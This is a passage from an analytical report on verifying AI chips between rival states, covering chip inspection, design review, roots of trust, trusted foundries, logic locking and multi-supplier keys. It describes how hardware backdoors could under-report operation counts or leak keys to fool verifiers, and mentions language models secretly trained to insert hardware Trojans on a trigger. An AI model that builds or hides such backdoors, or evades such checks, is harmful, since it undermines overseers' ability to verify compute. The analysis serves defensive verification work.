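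The number of false alarms would also grow. Dorschel and colleagues had 91 at 28 nm, or about 62,000 per billion cells. At a minute each, one analyst would need roughly six months of working days to check that many. A team could do it, provided the rate does not rise as features shrink.

Stacked memory adds to the work because inspectors would have to separate each stack in the package and examine its layers of silicon one by one. Changes to a memory array should be easier to notice, because the array is a regular grid and inspectors can compare each part with its neighbours, but the control circuits at the edge of the array and at the base of the stack are less regular. Inspectors would also need layouts from the memory makers.

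#### Imaging in parallel

Baker and colleagues propose three ways to divide up the work and reduce the delay. Inspectors could examine many sampled chips at the same time. They could use several electron beams on each layer, or cut the chip into slices. The machines that write lithography masks already have as many as 260,000 beams each, although these draw patterns rather than photograph them. Finally, inspectors could use a separate copy of the chip for each layer (up to about 100 in modern chips), strip each copy to a different depth, and photograph all the layers at once. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that these methods would require more equipment and destroy more chips.

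Using a separate copy for each layer works well if every chip carries the same change, because one of the copies will show it, but works badly if only a few chips are altered. Suppose that 1% of chips are altered, that the alteration is visible in just one of 100 layers, and that inspectors examine one layer of each chip. They then have a 1% chance of recognising an altered chip, and need almost 30,000 chips to be 95% confident of finding one, compared with 299 if they examined every layer. Extra microscopes and extra beams do not have this drawback.

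#### Inspecting only the security module

Baker and colleagues also suggest that inspectors could save time by photographing only certain parts of the chip, such as the security module that contains the root of trust. If the module and the circuits around it took up 1% of an 800 mm² chip, one microscope could photograph that area in about 300 hours at the 28 nm speed. For a sample of 299 chips, 20 microscopes would need about six months, or two years if the pixels had to be half as wide. A full scan of the same sample would take one microscope about a thousand years at the 28 nm speed.

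Inspecting the module closely would also help with the problem that firmware attests to itself during secure boot. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors delayer and scan the memory holding the first startup code, so that they can read the code directly.

The obvious place to hide a backdoor would then be elsewhere on the chip. The module signs whatever operation counts it receives, so a circuit outside it could reduce the counts before they arrived, and images of the module would still match the layout. Baker and colleagues warn that a module could even be a decoy with no functional role in the rest of the chip. Inspectors would therefore have to follow the module's connections at least to the counters and to the processor that loads the firmware. Including more of these circuits would reduce the time saved by inspecting only part of the chip.

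## Checking the design of an untrusted supplier

If a chip's designer puts a backdoor in the design, the finished chip will still match its layout. A verifier that distrusts the designer therefore has to check the design as well as the chip.

Baker and colleagues note that hardware security research often treats the manufacturer, or the company that assembles and tests the chips, as the suspect. This suits a company that sends its own layout to a foreign foundry, because it knows what it designed and only needs to check that it got the same circuit back. Customers have always known less about the design. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024) lists six assumptions people make when they rely on chips with confidential computing, and the first is that the maker designed the chip as it claims. Most customers can accept that assumption, but a verifier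 may face a designer that is working with the prover's government.

Such a designer could also lie about performance. If a chip can do 50% more operations per second than the designer admits, a prover whose chips all seem fully occupied with declared work still has a third of its real capacity free. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing new chips with known ones for a rough check. For a precise check, inspectors would delayer a chip to find how many operations it can do per clock tick, and measure its clock speed from its electromagnetic emissions.

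### From design code to layout

To trust a layout, the verifier has to establish that the design code contains no hidden function, that the netlist does the same thing as the code, and that the layout contains the netlist and nothing else. Baker and colleagues call checking whether a scanned layout matches the design code "hardware design attestation". They list it as an open problem, and wrote in early 2025 that the problems on their list were mostly receiving little or no work. Even with a complete solution, the verifier would still have to check the code itself for hidden functions.

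The code is the hardest part to check, because there is nothing to compare it with. Reviewers read it, run tests, and measure the tests' coverage, for instance the share of lines that have run at least once. High coverage can be misleading. Suppose a counter should add 1 for every arithmetic operation, but the designer makes it add 0 whenever the data equals a secret 64-bit value. This takes one line of code, which every test runs, so the line counts as covered even though no test has supplied the secret value. A stricter measure, which records whether each condition has been both true and false, would flag the line. A careful reader would also wonder why the counter depends on the data, but a competent attacker would make that dependence much less obvious.

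The other two comparisons are more mechanical. Chip companies already use equivalence checkers, programs that match the registers in the code with those in the netlist and prove that the logic between them computes the same results. Another standard program identifies the transistors and connections formed by the shapes in the layout and compares them with the netlist. Companies run both programs to catch mistakes made by their design software. A verifier could run its own copies if it had the code, the netlist, the layout and the foundry's cell library.

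Baker and colleagues add that the layout must contain no analogue additions, such as a tiny capacitor that charges a little each time a nearby wire switches and sets off a payload when full. A check designed for logic gates might overlook such a part because it does not work like one. They cite earlier work suggesting that inspectors could find even these additions by delayering selected areas.

#### Working backward from the chip

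If the designer withholds the netlist, or the verifier doubts it, inspectors can try to recover the circuit from images. After they delayer and image a chip, software identifies the cells and traces the wires between them. The semiconductor industry already does this to investigate faulty chips and to gather evidence for lawsuits over copied designs. But the method requires images of all the wiring, and any errors in the images or in identifying similar-looking cells carry over into the recovered netlist. That netlist also has no names or comments. Without design code to compare it with, analysts would have to work out what millions of gates do.

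#### Running the design software again

The verifier could also rerun the design software on the design code and check whether it produces the same layout. Baker and colleagues warn that this may be expensive, citing an Amazon estimate that designing a single modern chip uses 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. At an assumed $0.05 per core per hour, running 100,000 cores for a month would cost $3.6 million, which is less than the $9 million worth of chips that inspectors would destroy in a sample of 299.

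A more serious difficulty is that the software may not give the same result twice. To save time, it can vary the order of its work, so two runs may put the same cells in different places even without tampering, and a mismatch would not prove tampering. The designer would have to record every setting and software version, and accept slower runs that always give the same result. Even then, design software with a backdoor would add the same Trojan both times. An equivalence checker from an unrelated supplier would protect better against that. Since American companies sell most design software, China would probably want to write its own.

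### What a proof covers

Testing can only sample a circuit's behaviour, whereas formal verification proves mathematically that a stated property holds for every possible input. Baker and colleagues recommend formal verification for narrow designs, because it takes a lot of skilled work and is hard to apply to complex circuits.

Suppose a security module stores a 128-bit secret key in a register, and other parts of the chip can read the module's status over a shared set of wires called a bus. The designer wants to prove that the key never affects what appears on the bus. A formal tool can model two copies of the module that hold different keys and receive the same inputs, and show that no sequence of inputs makes their bus outputs differ. Testing could not establish this, because there are 2<sup>128</sup> possible keys.

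Before the chip goes to the factory, however, design software usually adds a test circuit that joins registers into a long chain. To find faulty chips, factory staff use the chain to shift the registers' contents out through a pin, one bit at a time. If the chain includes the key register, anyone who can switch on the test mode can read the key. The proof still holds for the design code, but that code did not include the chain. The equivalence checker may not reveal the problem either, because engineers commonly run it with the test mode set to off.

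A proof also covers only the properties that someone specified. A tool cannot check for the absence of hidden functions as a single property, so the verifier would need a full description of what the module should do in every situation, and a proof that it does exactly that. This may be realistic for a small module, but it is far beyond normal practice for a whole GPU. A proof about logic also does not cover physical effects, so the module could still leak its key through its power use.

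### What AI tools add

Researchers have trained AI models to do some of the reviewers' work. *TrojanLoC* uses a language model trained on design code to turn each module and each line into a list of numbers. A smaller program then learns to use these numbers to distinguish clean code from Trojans. *TrojanLoC* scored 0.99 at deciding whether a module contained a Trojan and up to 0.93 at identifying the lines responsible. Both are versions of the F1 score, which combines the share of Trojans found with the share of alarms that were correct and has a maximum of 1.

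The test was much easier than a real inspection. The AI model GPT-4.1 had written all the Trojans, each design had only one module, and about 80% of the designs contained a Trojan. A program that flagged every design would have scored 0.89. In a real chip nearly every module is clean, so false alarms matter far more. A detector that found 99% of Trojans and wrongly flagged 4% of clean modules would also have scored 0.99 on the test. On a chip with 10,000 clean modules and one malicious one, it would raise about 400 false alarms. It would still save reviewers a lot of reading, provided it flagged the malicious module.

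It is doubtful that checking a design will reveal a Trojan built to evade detection. *TrojanGYM* (Sreekumar, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that up to 68.75% of its new AI-written Trojans escaped modern detectors. An improved detector caught 60% of the hardest ones, while its predecessor caught none. Other tools search the netlist instead of the code. *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans* (2026) presents one that needs no golden chip, though its developers tested it only on the design settings and cell libraries of a single contest.

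Language models can also write design code, which gives the verifier another supplier to worry about. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) deals with models that someone has secretly trained to insert a Trojan when a request contains a certain trigger. In tests on three models, the attack succeeded 89% of the time on average. A defence applied while the model writes reduced this to under 2%.

AI is more dependable where another tool can check its output. A formal tool will reject a faulty proof proposed by a model, but nobody may notice if the model wrongly declares a module free of backdoors. Baker and colleagues expect that AI could make formal verification cheaper and extend it to more designs, although people would still have to judge whether the proved properties were the important ones.

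Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, likewise conclude that engineers must back up AI findings with simulations and formal reasoning. They tried this on an AI accelerator whose design Nvidia has published. An automated system of language models examined the module that receives configuration requests, suspected that it did not check who was sending them, and wrote tests. In simulation, the module forwarded 30 of 31 requests to other parts of the accelerator without checking for permission. The remaining request was for an unused address. This is good evidence about the module, but Hasan and colleagues do not claim that finished chips are vulnerable, since that depends on whether untrusted circuits can reach the module.

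### Open designs for the root of trust

The root of trust is small enough for outsiders to review thoroughly, and two projects have published design code for one. One of them, OpenTitan, is a separate security chip that Google and its partners have developed over seven years. According to Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026), Chromebooks with the chip were on sale by March 2026, and Google expected to install it in its data centres later that year. Nuvoton, a Taiwanese company, makes the first version.

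Caliptra is a block that companies build into their own processors. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded the project in 2022. The specification from CHIPS Alliance (2025), the open-hardware group that hosts it, reports commitments to use Caliptra in Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and in AMD's server chips. The specification also covers GPUs but mentions no commitment for Nvidia's. Caliptra reuses some OpenTitan components, according to *OpenTitan ships in Chromebooks first production deployment* from lowRISC, the non-profit that looks after OpenTitan. Reuse saves reviewers work, but a flaw in a shared component could affect both designs.

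OpenTitan and Caliptra have both had more public checking than is usual for security hardware. Google reports that OpenTitan's tests reach more than 90% coverage and that over 40,000 of them run every night. The German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC has also examined the manufactured chips. Its *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* describes tests against a strong attacker, and its *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* says the work found important weaknesses and ways to harden the chip. For Caliptra, the Microsoft blog post *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025) describes formal verification by outside firms, independent security reviews and published test results.

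Most of this work looks for mistakes and for weaknesses that an outside attacker could exploit, not for backdoors that the designers added. It is useful to a rival state mainly because the state can repeat it and search for backdoors itself. The task is manageable in size. Bryankel gives Caliptra's size as 1,640,145 gates, about 62% of which are for cryptography and key storage. At four transistors per gate, that is less than 0.01% of the transistors in an H100. The specification gives the block's area as about a quarter of a square millimetre. At the speed Puschner and colleagues achieved for 28 nm, one microscope could photograph that area in about nine hours.

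A rival state would have much less influence over changes to the design. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), a conference presentation, explains that anyone may contribute, but that a committee of the four founding companies, all American, decides major technical questions by a three-quarters vote. China could use the published code to make its own version, but would have to persuade the United States to trust that version.

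#### Is the open block a decoy?

A root of trust can work exactly as published and still be the kind of decoy that Baker and colleagues warn about. Caliptra's specification describes a "passive" mode in which the surrounding chip fetches its own startup firmware, computes the hash and passes it to Caliptra, which stores it and later signs it. A malicious chip could pass along the hash of the approved firmware and run something else, and Caliptra would then sign a false report.

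The newer "subsystem" mode reduces this risk. Caliptra itself receives and measures the firmware for the controller that starts the rest of the chip, and lets the controller run only if the firmware passes. The controller then needs Caliptra's authorisation for each further piece of firmware. But inspectors would still have to examine the operation counters and any other route for loading code. Those circuits are not part of Caliptra, so the chip company would have to disclose them separately, even if its root of trust were completely open.

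### Does openness create trust?

In *Can We Build Trustable Hardware?*, an essay on his blog bunniestudios, Huang argues that open hardware is exactly as trustworthy as closed hardware, because people have no inherent reason to trust either. He had built an open-source laptop and had earlier altered the masks of chips whose designs were supposedly finished, which taught him how easily hardware can change after the design stage.

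Huang compares hardware with software. Experts can review a program's source code, and anyone can then compile it and compute a hash. If the hash matches that of the copy on a user's computer, the user has the program that the experts reviewed, and can confirm this just before running it. Huang points out that there is no "hardware hash function". A thorough inspection usually destroys the chip, so nobody thoroughly inspects the chip they will use. Huang calls OpenTitan valuable but insufficient.

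Huang was writing about individuals who want to protect their private conversations, but a state can afford to inspect a sample of chips. Inspection helps against a dishonest foundry, and an open design helps against a dishonest designer. Huang is therefore right that openness alone does not establish trust, but it makes a large difference to a verifier that can also inspect chips.

Flashbots suggests a way to check that a chip matches its published netlist when the layout has to stay secret. The foundry would give a committee access to the layout and to the foundry's design kit, the confidential files that describe its cells and manufacturing rules. The members would check that the layout follows from the public netlist and that images of a chip match the layout. If every member had to agree, one honest member could block a false statement. Flashbots acknowledges that a committee chosen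 by the foundry would deserve only limited trust. In an agreement between states, each side could appoint its own members. Cryptographic proofs could in principle replace the committee, but they might take too much computation.

Bellemare raises a possibility closer to a hardware hash. A physical unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit that derives a number from tiny accidental differences between transistors. If a chip derived its key from its whole circuitry in this way, any later alteration would change the key. But every chip would have a different key, so a new chip's key could not be checked against a known correct value. The method could show that a chip had not changed since someone inspected it, but not that it was sound to begin with.

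Huang's own solution is a simple communication device built around an FPGA, a chip whose circuit the user configures after buying it. The user can place the logic at random, so a manufacturer cannot know which few cells to tamper with, and the user also generates the secret keys. An FPGA would be far too inefficient to replace an AI chip's arithmetic circuits, so this approach suits small checking devices better.

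### Who makes the secret key?

A perfect design does not help if someone has a copy of the chip's key. Under Caliptra's specification, either the chip's own random-number generator or an outside machine can generate the 512-bit secret from which the chip derives its identity key. If an outside machine generates the secret, the factory copies it into the chip. Like O'Gara and colleagues, Flashbots prefers that the chip generate the secret, though factory staff might still read it from an unprotected chip. The specification also warns that, with the first version of Caliptra, someone between the chip and the vendor's certificate authority could have submitted a false key for certification.

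Bellemare would instead use a PUF, which derives the key from differences between transistors that the maker cannot choose or predict. The chip derives the key again each time it powers up, so it does not have to store it. Some earlier designs assumed that the manufacturer might try to read the key but would otherwise build the chip correctly. Bellemare drops that assumption, as is appropriate between rival states. PUFs have weaknesses too. Researchers have reconstructed the key of one type very accurately from electron microscope images. A malicious designer could also install a fake PUF that computes the key from the chip's serial number, and only examining the circuit would expose it.

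Caliptra has another protection against stolen factory secrets. After delivery, the owner can have up to 32 bytes of random data burned into the chip. The chip then derives a new identity key from the factory secret and this data, so a thief who has only the factory secret cannot compute the new key.

This protects an honest owner from a dishonest factory, but in AI verification the owner is the prover. If the prover's own chip industry gave it the factory secret, the prover would know both ingredients and could forge the chip's signature on an ordinary computer. To prevent this, the prover and the verifier could each supply 16 bytes, so that neither knew all 32. Inspectors would have to be present, because otherwise someone with the factory secret could register an ordinary computer as a chip. They would also need to enter the verifier's share without letting the prover's equipment record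 it.

### Who signs the firmware?

Caliptra limits the designer's control over firmware by requiring both the vendor and the owner to sign Caliptra's own firmware. The chip's attestation identifies the owner's key. OpenTitan lets a buyer take ownership of the chip. Google presents this as a way to move away from shared signing and give the buyer full control of updates.

Full control suits a buyer who distrusts the maker, but it would be a mistake in AI verification, because the prover could sign firmware that gave false counts. Requiring signatures from both the prover and the verifier would be better, since neither could then install malicious firmware without the other's approval. Either party could also block an urgent security fix, so the agreement would need an emergency procedure.

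The designer's old key must stop working as well. Baker and colleagues note that cryptographic systems commonly allow keys to be revoked, which prevents a stolen key from becoming a permanent weakness. But the chip's own circuits have to carry out the revocation, and a backdoor could make them keep accepting the old key. The startup code in read-only memory cannot be updated, so Apple could not electronically repair the flaws that researchers found in its version.

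Baker and colleagues suggest that the prover and verifier avoid relying on the designer's reference values by producing their own together. They would simulate a correct startup and record the hashes on a protected computer, so that the prover did not have to reveal private code. If both sides had also reviewed the firmware's source code and compiled it themselves, a match would mean that the chip reported running firmware they had both read. Both sides would already need reason to trust the protected computer, since otherwise it would raise the same problem as the chip.

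### The cost of disclosure

All these checks require companies to show outsiders information they normally keep secret, and the chip's designer does not own all of it. Flashbots explains that designers often license parts such as memory controllers from other firms and are not allowed to publish them. A layout also reveals details of the foundry's design kit, so confidentiality agreements with the foundry usually forbid publishing the layout. This is why OpenTitan can publish its design code but not its layout.

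A designer could avoid the restriction by using an open design kit, but Bellemare's 2024 list includes none for a process newer than 90 nm. Flashbots estimates that making the same chip at 130 nm instead of 28 nm can cost 20 times as much and make power use or speed 5 to 10 times worse. That might be acceptable for a small security chip, but an AI chip could not compete.

Baker and colleagues think disclosure may be less harmful than it first appears. Companies would gain confidence in the security of their products, AI tools could help find flaws in the disclosed code, and thieves have reportedly already stolen much of the design of leading AI chips. The point about theft is weak, because a company can still lose a great deal by handing over a complete, current design. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China and would be very reluctant to give Chinese engineers the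 layout of one. Disclosure could also help attackers find accidental flaws before the maker fixes them.

The two sides could reduce these losses by letting inspectors study the design in a guarded room, on computers they could not copy from. The inspectors would still remember what they learned, and some might later work for a competitor. The companies could also disclose only the root of trust, the counters and the connections between them, which would protect most of the valuable arithmetic circuitry. But then nobody on the verifier's side would have examined the rest of the chip.

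## Trusted factories, split production and chips from several suppliers

Inspectors and design reviewers try to find backdoors. A buyer can also try to make them harder to insert, by using a factory it trusts or by hiding information from one it distrusts. Alternatively, it can accept that some parts may be bad and combine parts from suppliers that are unlikely to conspire. The buyer must still trust somebody to be honest, but who that is depends on the approach.

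### The US Trusted Foundry programme

Since 2004, the US Defense Department has run a scheme for buying chips from approved factories. Blessing (2025), in *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025*, traces it to a 2003 call for secure access to chips for weapons, intelligence and communications. IBM was the only foundry at first, under a ten-year contract. The scheme later expanded to include design, packaging and testing firms, so the Potomac Institute, a US think tank, calls the name "Trusted Foundry" a misnomer.

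The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), an agency of the department, accredits the suppliers. DMEA's *Trusted Supplier Program* uses "trusted" to mean confidence gained by assessing the integrity of people and processes. An accredited supplier must keep a documented chain of custody for its chips and protect them from tampering and reverse engineering. In the systems the rule covers, the department must use accredited suppliers for chips designed or made specially for a military purpose. Accreditation lets a firm bid for orders but does not guarantee it any.

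In 2023 the US Air Force's chief scientist led a panel of 27 experts who examined how well this works. Their report, Coleman (2023), *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort*, describes the Trusted Foundry as a set of security controls added to a commercial production line and overseen by two government agencies. The panel described the approach as trusting humans. It found that the programme mainly keeps classified designs secret, and relies on normal commercial practice to keep the chips free of changes without verifying that it does. The panel thought it reasonable to assume that staff with security clearances had not sabotaged production, but impossible to prove. Accreditation is therefore fairly weak evidence against a hardware backdoor, even for the American government.

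It also does not cover the most advanced chips. In 2014 IBM agreed to pay GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take over IBM's chip factories. GlobalFoundries' main investor was an arm of the government of the United Arab Emirates, so the deal needed approval from the US committee that reviews foreign investment. In 2018 GlobalFoundries stopped developing processes finer than 12 nm. DMEA accredited the company's 12 nm process in March 2023, and Coleman's panel found no plan to accredit anything more advanced, although the leading AI chips use much finer processes.

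The programme continues at 12 nm and above. GlobalFoundries signed a new ten-year contract in September 2023, worth $3.1 billion according to Munoz's *US DoD signs billion-dollar semiconductor deal*. For finer processes the government has turned to Intel, which received $3 billion in 2024 for the Secure Enclave programme. On 28 July 2026 Intel announced that it had finished the preparatory work, in which defence companies made and tested prototypes on its leading-edge 18A process. Intel described this as a path to high-volume trusted production, but did not mention DMEA accreditation. DMEA has also invited other American foundries to compete for contracts worth up to $500 million, according to GovCon Wire's *DMEA Issues Solicitation for Potential $500M Rapid Assured Access Contract Vehicle*.

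The department relies on commercial factories because its orders are small. The National Academies concluded that neither the department nor its suppliers could maintain a leading-edge factory just for defence chips. Volume is less of an obstacle for AI chips, which sell in large enough numbers to occupy whole production lines. A government that wanted extra controls on such a line would have to pay only for the controls.

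### A factory that both sides could trust

An accredited American factory would do little to reassure China. Its staff have clearances because the US government considers them loyal, but that government is the one China suspects. The rules that protect classified designs would also keep Chinese inspectors out. A Chinese factory with cleared Chinese staff would not reassure the United States, for the same reasons. TSMC would be a doubtful third party because it is in Taiwan, which China claims as its own territory and which depends on American military support.

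Rival states could instead put their own inspectors into a commercial factory. They would first agree on a layout. Mask makers already have machines that compare a finished mask with the design file without damaging the mask, so inspectors could check every mask before production began. One set of masks prints many chips, which makes checking masks far cheaper than delayering a sample of chips. The inspectors would then need seals and cameras to make sure the factory used only those masks.

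Printing patterns is only part of making a chip, though. Wafers spend months passing through sealed machines, where software controls the heat, the etching and the dose of impurities. A camera can show a container of wafers entering a machine, but not what the machine does to them. Becker and colleagues described a doping Trojan that needs no change to the masks that print the wiring, so inspectors would also have to check the masks and machine settings for the doping steps.

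The factory's own records could fill some of this gap. The Defense Department is developing a method called microelectronics quantifiable assurance, which uses data that factories already collect for quality control. An unexpected delay might mean someone had time to tamper with a batch, and unusual settings might mean the batch was treated differently. In a pilot, two design teams had three chips made at two foundries, and all of them delivered the data the government requested. But Coleman reports that sharing proprietary data was a major barrier and the teams compiled much of it by hand. The panel also objected to the method's name, arguing that assurance cannot be measured. The DoD Office of Inspector General found the department behind schedule in setting the standards such a system needs, which were due in January 2021.

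These records come from the factory, so a rival state would have the same reason to doubt them as it has to doubt a chip's reports. A factory that altered a batch could also alter the log. Hiding the change would be harder if inspectors had their own record of when each container entered and left each machine, and could take wafers without warning for delayering.

Coleman's panel ranked making masks and wafers as the least risky stages of production, and design, verification, packaging and testing as the riskiest. Like Sahu's similar comparison, this ranking applies to attacks by an intruder, whose changes a closely monitored foundry would probably notice, but not to a foundry that tampers with the chips itself. Still, it is a good reason not to leave the packaging plant unguarded while supervising the foundry closely.

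Even a customer as powerful as the Defense Department may not get all the design information it asks for, and a foreign inspector would have less leverage. The Department required the suppliers of a military satellite-navigation chip to hand over all their design information, but licensing terms kept some critical purchased blocks out of the files. This limited the Department's ability to rebuild and check the design.

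### Hiding the design from the foundry

A designer that distrusts its foundry can split production between two factories. An advanced foundry makes the transistors and the lowest, finest layers of wiring, and a second factory that the designer trusts adds the upper layers. The upper wires are wider, so the second factory can use older equipment. The first foundry sees all the cells but not all the connections, so it may be unable to tell which wire carries a secret key or an operation count.

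The foundry can still guess which loose ends belong together from their positions, because design software puts connected cells close together to keep the wires short. The designer can spread the cells out to mislead the foundry, but the longer wires make the chip slower and less efficient. The two factories also have to align their layers precisely, and the first has to be willing to ship half-finished wafers. Split production doesn't protect against changes that need no knowledge of the missing wires, such as sabotage of a circuit the foundry can recognise from its cells alone.

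#### Filling the empty space

Another defence is to leave the foundry no room for extra circuits. Trippel, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries*, write that cells typically occupy only 60% to 70% of the available positions, or sites, in a layout, and the rest are left empty to make room for the wires. The foundry cannot make the chip larger without the designer noticing, so an added Trojan has to fit into these gaps.

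Trippel and colleagues broke the attacker's job into three tasks: finding enough free sites, reaching the wire to be attacked, and connecting the two without a delay that would stop the Trojan working. They then wrote software that counts the ways of doing all three in a given layout. The space required varies enormously between the Trojans they considered:

| Trojan | Added cells | Sites needed |
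|---|---|---|
| A2, analogue version | 2 | 20 |
| Privilege escalation | 25 | 342 |
| A2, digital version | 91 | 1,444 |
| Key leak | 187 | 2,553 |

A2 is a processor attack that gives an ordinary program full control of the machine. Its analogue version is very small because a tiny capacitor replaces a digital counter.

Trippel and colleagues analysed more than 60 layouts of three designs, a processor and two accelerators, all for a 45 nm process. Some published defences had no useful effect. Others reduced the attacker's options but still left tens to thousands of ways to insert a Trojan. One reason is that an attacker can remove ordinary filler cells without affecting the chip's function. Filler whose removal would be detectable needs wiring, and a chip doesn't have enough room to wire it everywhere. Trippel and colleagues recommend crowding the wires around sensitive circuits as well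 as filling the empty sites.

#### Locking the circuit

Logic locking fills space with cells that the chip needs to work. For example, the designer can add a gate that passes a signal unchanged if a key bit is 0 and inverts it if the bit is 1, and design the surrounding circuit so that only one of these is correct. A trusted party loads the key after production, so the foundry makes the chip without knowing whether the gate should invert the signal.

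*TroLLoc* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) combined locking with dense layouts on twelve small test designs. The method raised the share of occupied sites to between 94% and 99% and cut the number of open sites by about 90%. Power use rose by about 18% on average, ranging from 1% in a layout that was already fairly full to 45% in one that had been half empty. The loss of speed was at most about 3% of the clock period.

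The researchers then tried to insert nine Trojans. The better of the method's two versions made insertion harder in eight cases. In six of those, insertion became impractical because the result broke too many manufacturing or timing rules. The method did not prevent any of the nine outright. Even the fullest layout had 185 open sites, nine times as many as the analogue A2 Trojan needs. The winning teams in a 2023 contest on the same problem had not fully prevented insertion either.

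A foundry could first try to work out the key. Wang and colleagues tested one version of their locking scheme with a machine-learning attack that had correctly guessed between 69% and 98% of the bits it attempted in an earlier scheme. On ten of the twelve designs, the attack did about as well as random guessing. On the other two, it got about two-thirds of its guesses right but attempted only a few bits.

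This test assumed that the foundry had no working chip to study, which is true of the first batch. But a popular AI chip stays in production for a long time, so the foundry could buy an unlocked chip from the first batch, compare its outputs with those of the locked design to help recover the key, and alter a later batch. To prevent this, designers would have to change the locking between batches and pay for new masks.

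An 18% rise in power use would be a serious drawback for a whole AI chip, because buyers already struggle to find enough electricity. It would be more acceptable in a security module that takes up a tiny part of the chip. Filling and locking are defenses against added circuits, but an attacker who swaps one cell for a lookalike needs no extra space. Locking may still make it harder for that attacker to choose the right cell.

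All these measures also assume that the designer, who chooses the layout and knows the locking key, is honest. They would therefore do little to protect a government against a rival's whole chip industry, which includes designers as well as factories.

### Keeping triggers away from a backdoor

Adam Waksman and Simha Sethumadhavan of Columbia University studied chips whose design itself contains blocks from untrusted sources. *Producing Trustworthy Hardware Using Untrusted Components, Personnel and Resources* (Waksman 2014) describes several layers of defence. A program first searches the design for wires that almost never influence the result, because circuits that recognise a rare trigger behave this way. The designer then adds circuits that keep triggers from reaching any backdoor the search missed.

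These circuits deal with the three kinds of trigger that a digital backdoor can wait for without showing itself in testing.

The backdoor can be set to activate after a certain time. A 40-bit counter that advances a billion times a second takes about 18 minutes to run out. Tests of a new design are slow and may cover only 10 million ticks, which a finished chip completes in a hundredth of a second. The defence is to cut the power to each block before it has run for more ticks than the tests covered, which resets any counter. Before each cut, the chip moves the data it still needs out of the block, and it reloads the data afterwards.

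A backdoor can activate when it receives one particular value. To prevent this, the chip can scramble the data before it reaches the suspect block, in a way that still lets the block do its job. If the block squares numbers and the input is 5, the chip can multiply it by a random 3 and send 15. The block returns 225, and the chip divides by 9 to get 25. The block never receives the 5, so an attacker who chose 5 as the trigger cannot deliver it. For a block that only stores or moves data, the chip can flip a random selection of bits on the way in and flip them back on the way out.

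It can also wait for a sequence of values. The chip then changes the order of the requests or mixes in dummy ones.

Waksman and Sethumadhavan built these protections into the design of a small microcontroller, which increased its area by less than 8%. The method could not protect the adder, so the design included two adders. Other circuits can check for a payload that activates anyway, for instance by comparing the number of instructions that enter a block with the number that leave it. That check fails if the neighbouring blocks that supply the two counts are also malicious.

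This system depends on a small trusted part. At least one honest designer has to add the protective circuits after everyone else has finished, and nobody may change the design afterwards. To check that the foundry has not left the circuits out, Waksman intertwines them with a "beacon", a circuit that draws a recognisable pattern of power when it receives a secret key known to the people testing the finished chip but not to the foundry.

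The protections would be attractive in AI verification because they work even if the prover chooses the chip's inputs. But they depend on an honest designer, who may be hard to find. If the verifier suspects the whole company, the verifier's own engineer would have to add the last circuits, and the company would have to send that version to the foundry. The protections also wouldn't stop backdoors that need no trigger, such as a counter that always reports 90% of the true number of operations.

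### A simple chip that checks a fast one

Checking an answer can take much less work than computing it. *Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby et al., 2016) presents a design that uses this difference. An advanced but untrusted foundry makes a fast chip, which produces a mathematical proof along with each result. A trusted factory with older technology makes a slower chip, which checks the proofs. This is worthwhile only if the two chips together outperform a trusted chip that does the whole job alone, and the design achieved this for some types of computation.

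AI chips spend most of their time multiplying matrices, and Freivalds' algorithm is a particularly simple way to check the results. Suppose a fast chip returns C as the product of two n-by-n matrices, A and B. The checker picks a column r of random zeros and ones, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r. The two always agree if C is correct, and they agree at most half the time if it is wrong.

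The multiplication takes about 2n<sup>3</sup> operations, and the check about 6n<sup>2</sup>. With n = 10,000, that is 2 trillion operations against 600 million. Repeating the check with 20 random columns reduces the chance of accepting a wrong answer to less than one in a million, and takes 0.6% as many operations as the multiplication. But the checker has to read all three matrices, so on a real system moving the data could take longer than the arithmetic.

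This could make a rival's chips usable in a neutral data centre that re-ran declared work, because false results would be easy to catch. It would not show that a chip had kept the data secret or done no other work. A prover could return correct answers for every declared task while hiding a training run, so detecting undeclared work would take other evidence, such as measurements by equipment the verifier owns.

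### Several chips that share a key

Secret keys are easier to protect by combining chips from different suppliers. In 2017, Mavroudis and colleagues built a key-guarding device from more than a hundred security processors. Each processor generates its own random number, and the key is in effect the sum of these numbers, so no processor ever holds the whole key. To sign a message, each processor computes a partial signature from its own number, and the device adds the parts. Someone who knows all the numbers except one cannot work out the sum, so a single honest processor is enough to keep the key secret.

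For an AI agreement, an American company could supply one processor and a Chinese company another, with every attestation requiring the parts of the signing key held in both. Each country would know that the other could not forge a signature alone, and neither would have to trust a neutral supplier. As with jointly signed firmware, though, either country could block attestation by withholding its part. Splitting the key also does not ensure that the operation counter is accurate.

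### How independent are the suppliers?

The benefit of several suppliers depends on how likely they are to fail together. Suppose that a system accepts a statement if two out of three chips agree. Each chip has a different supplier, and each supplier has a 10% chance, independent of the others, of being under the same adversary's control. The chance that the adversary controls at least two is

3 × 0.1<sup>2</sup> × 0.9 + 0.1<sup>3</sup> = 0.028

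or 2.8%, which is much better than the 10% risk from one supplier.

Now suppose that all three use the same foundry, which has a separate 5% chance of being under the adversary's control. If it is, all three chips are bad. The chance that the adversary controls a majority becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.028 = 0.0766

or about 7.7%. Most of the benefit has gone. Adding suppliers or requiring them all to agree helps very little, because neither can reduce the risk below 5%:

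| Rule for accepting a statement | Independent suppliers | Suppliers with a shared foundry |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 agree | 2.8% | 7.7% |
| 3 of 5 agree | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| 3 of 3 agree | 0.1% | 5.1% |

The figures are invented, but shared suppliers are a real problem. TSMC makes the leading AI chips of Nvidia, AMD and Google. All three companies also depend on the same few suppliers of memory and design software, and AMD and Google plan to use the same root of trust, Caliptra, in some of their chips. Buying from all three may therefore provide much less independence than it seems to.

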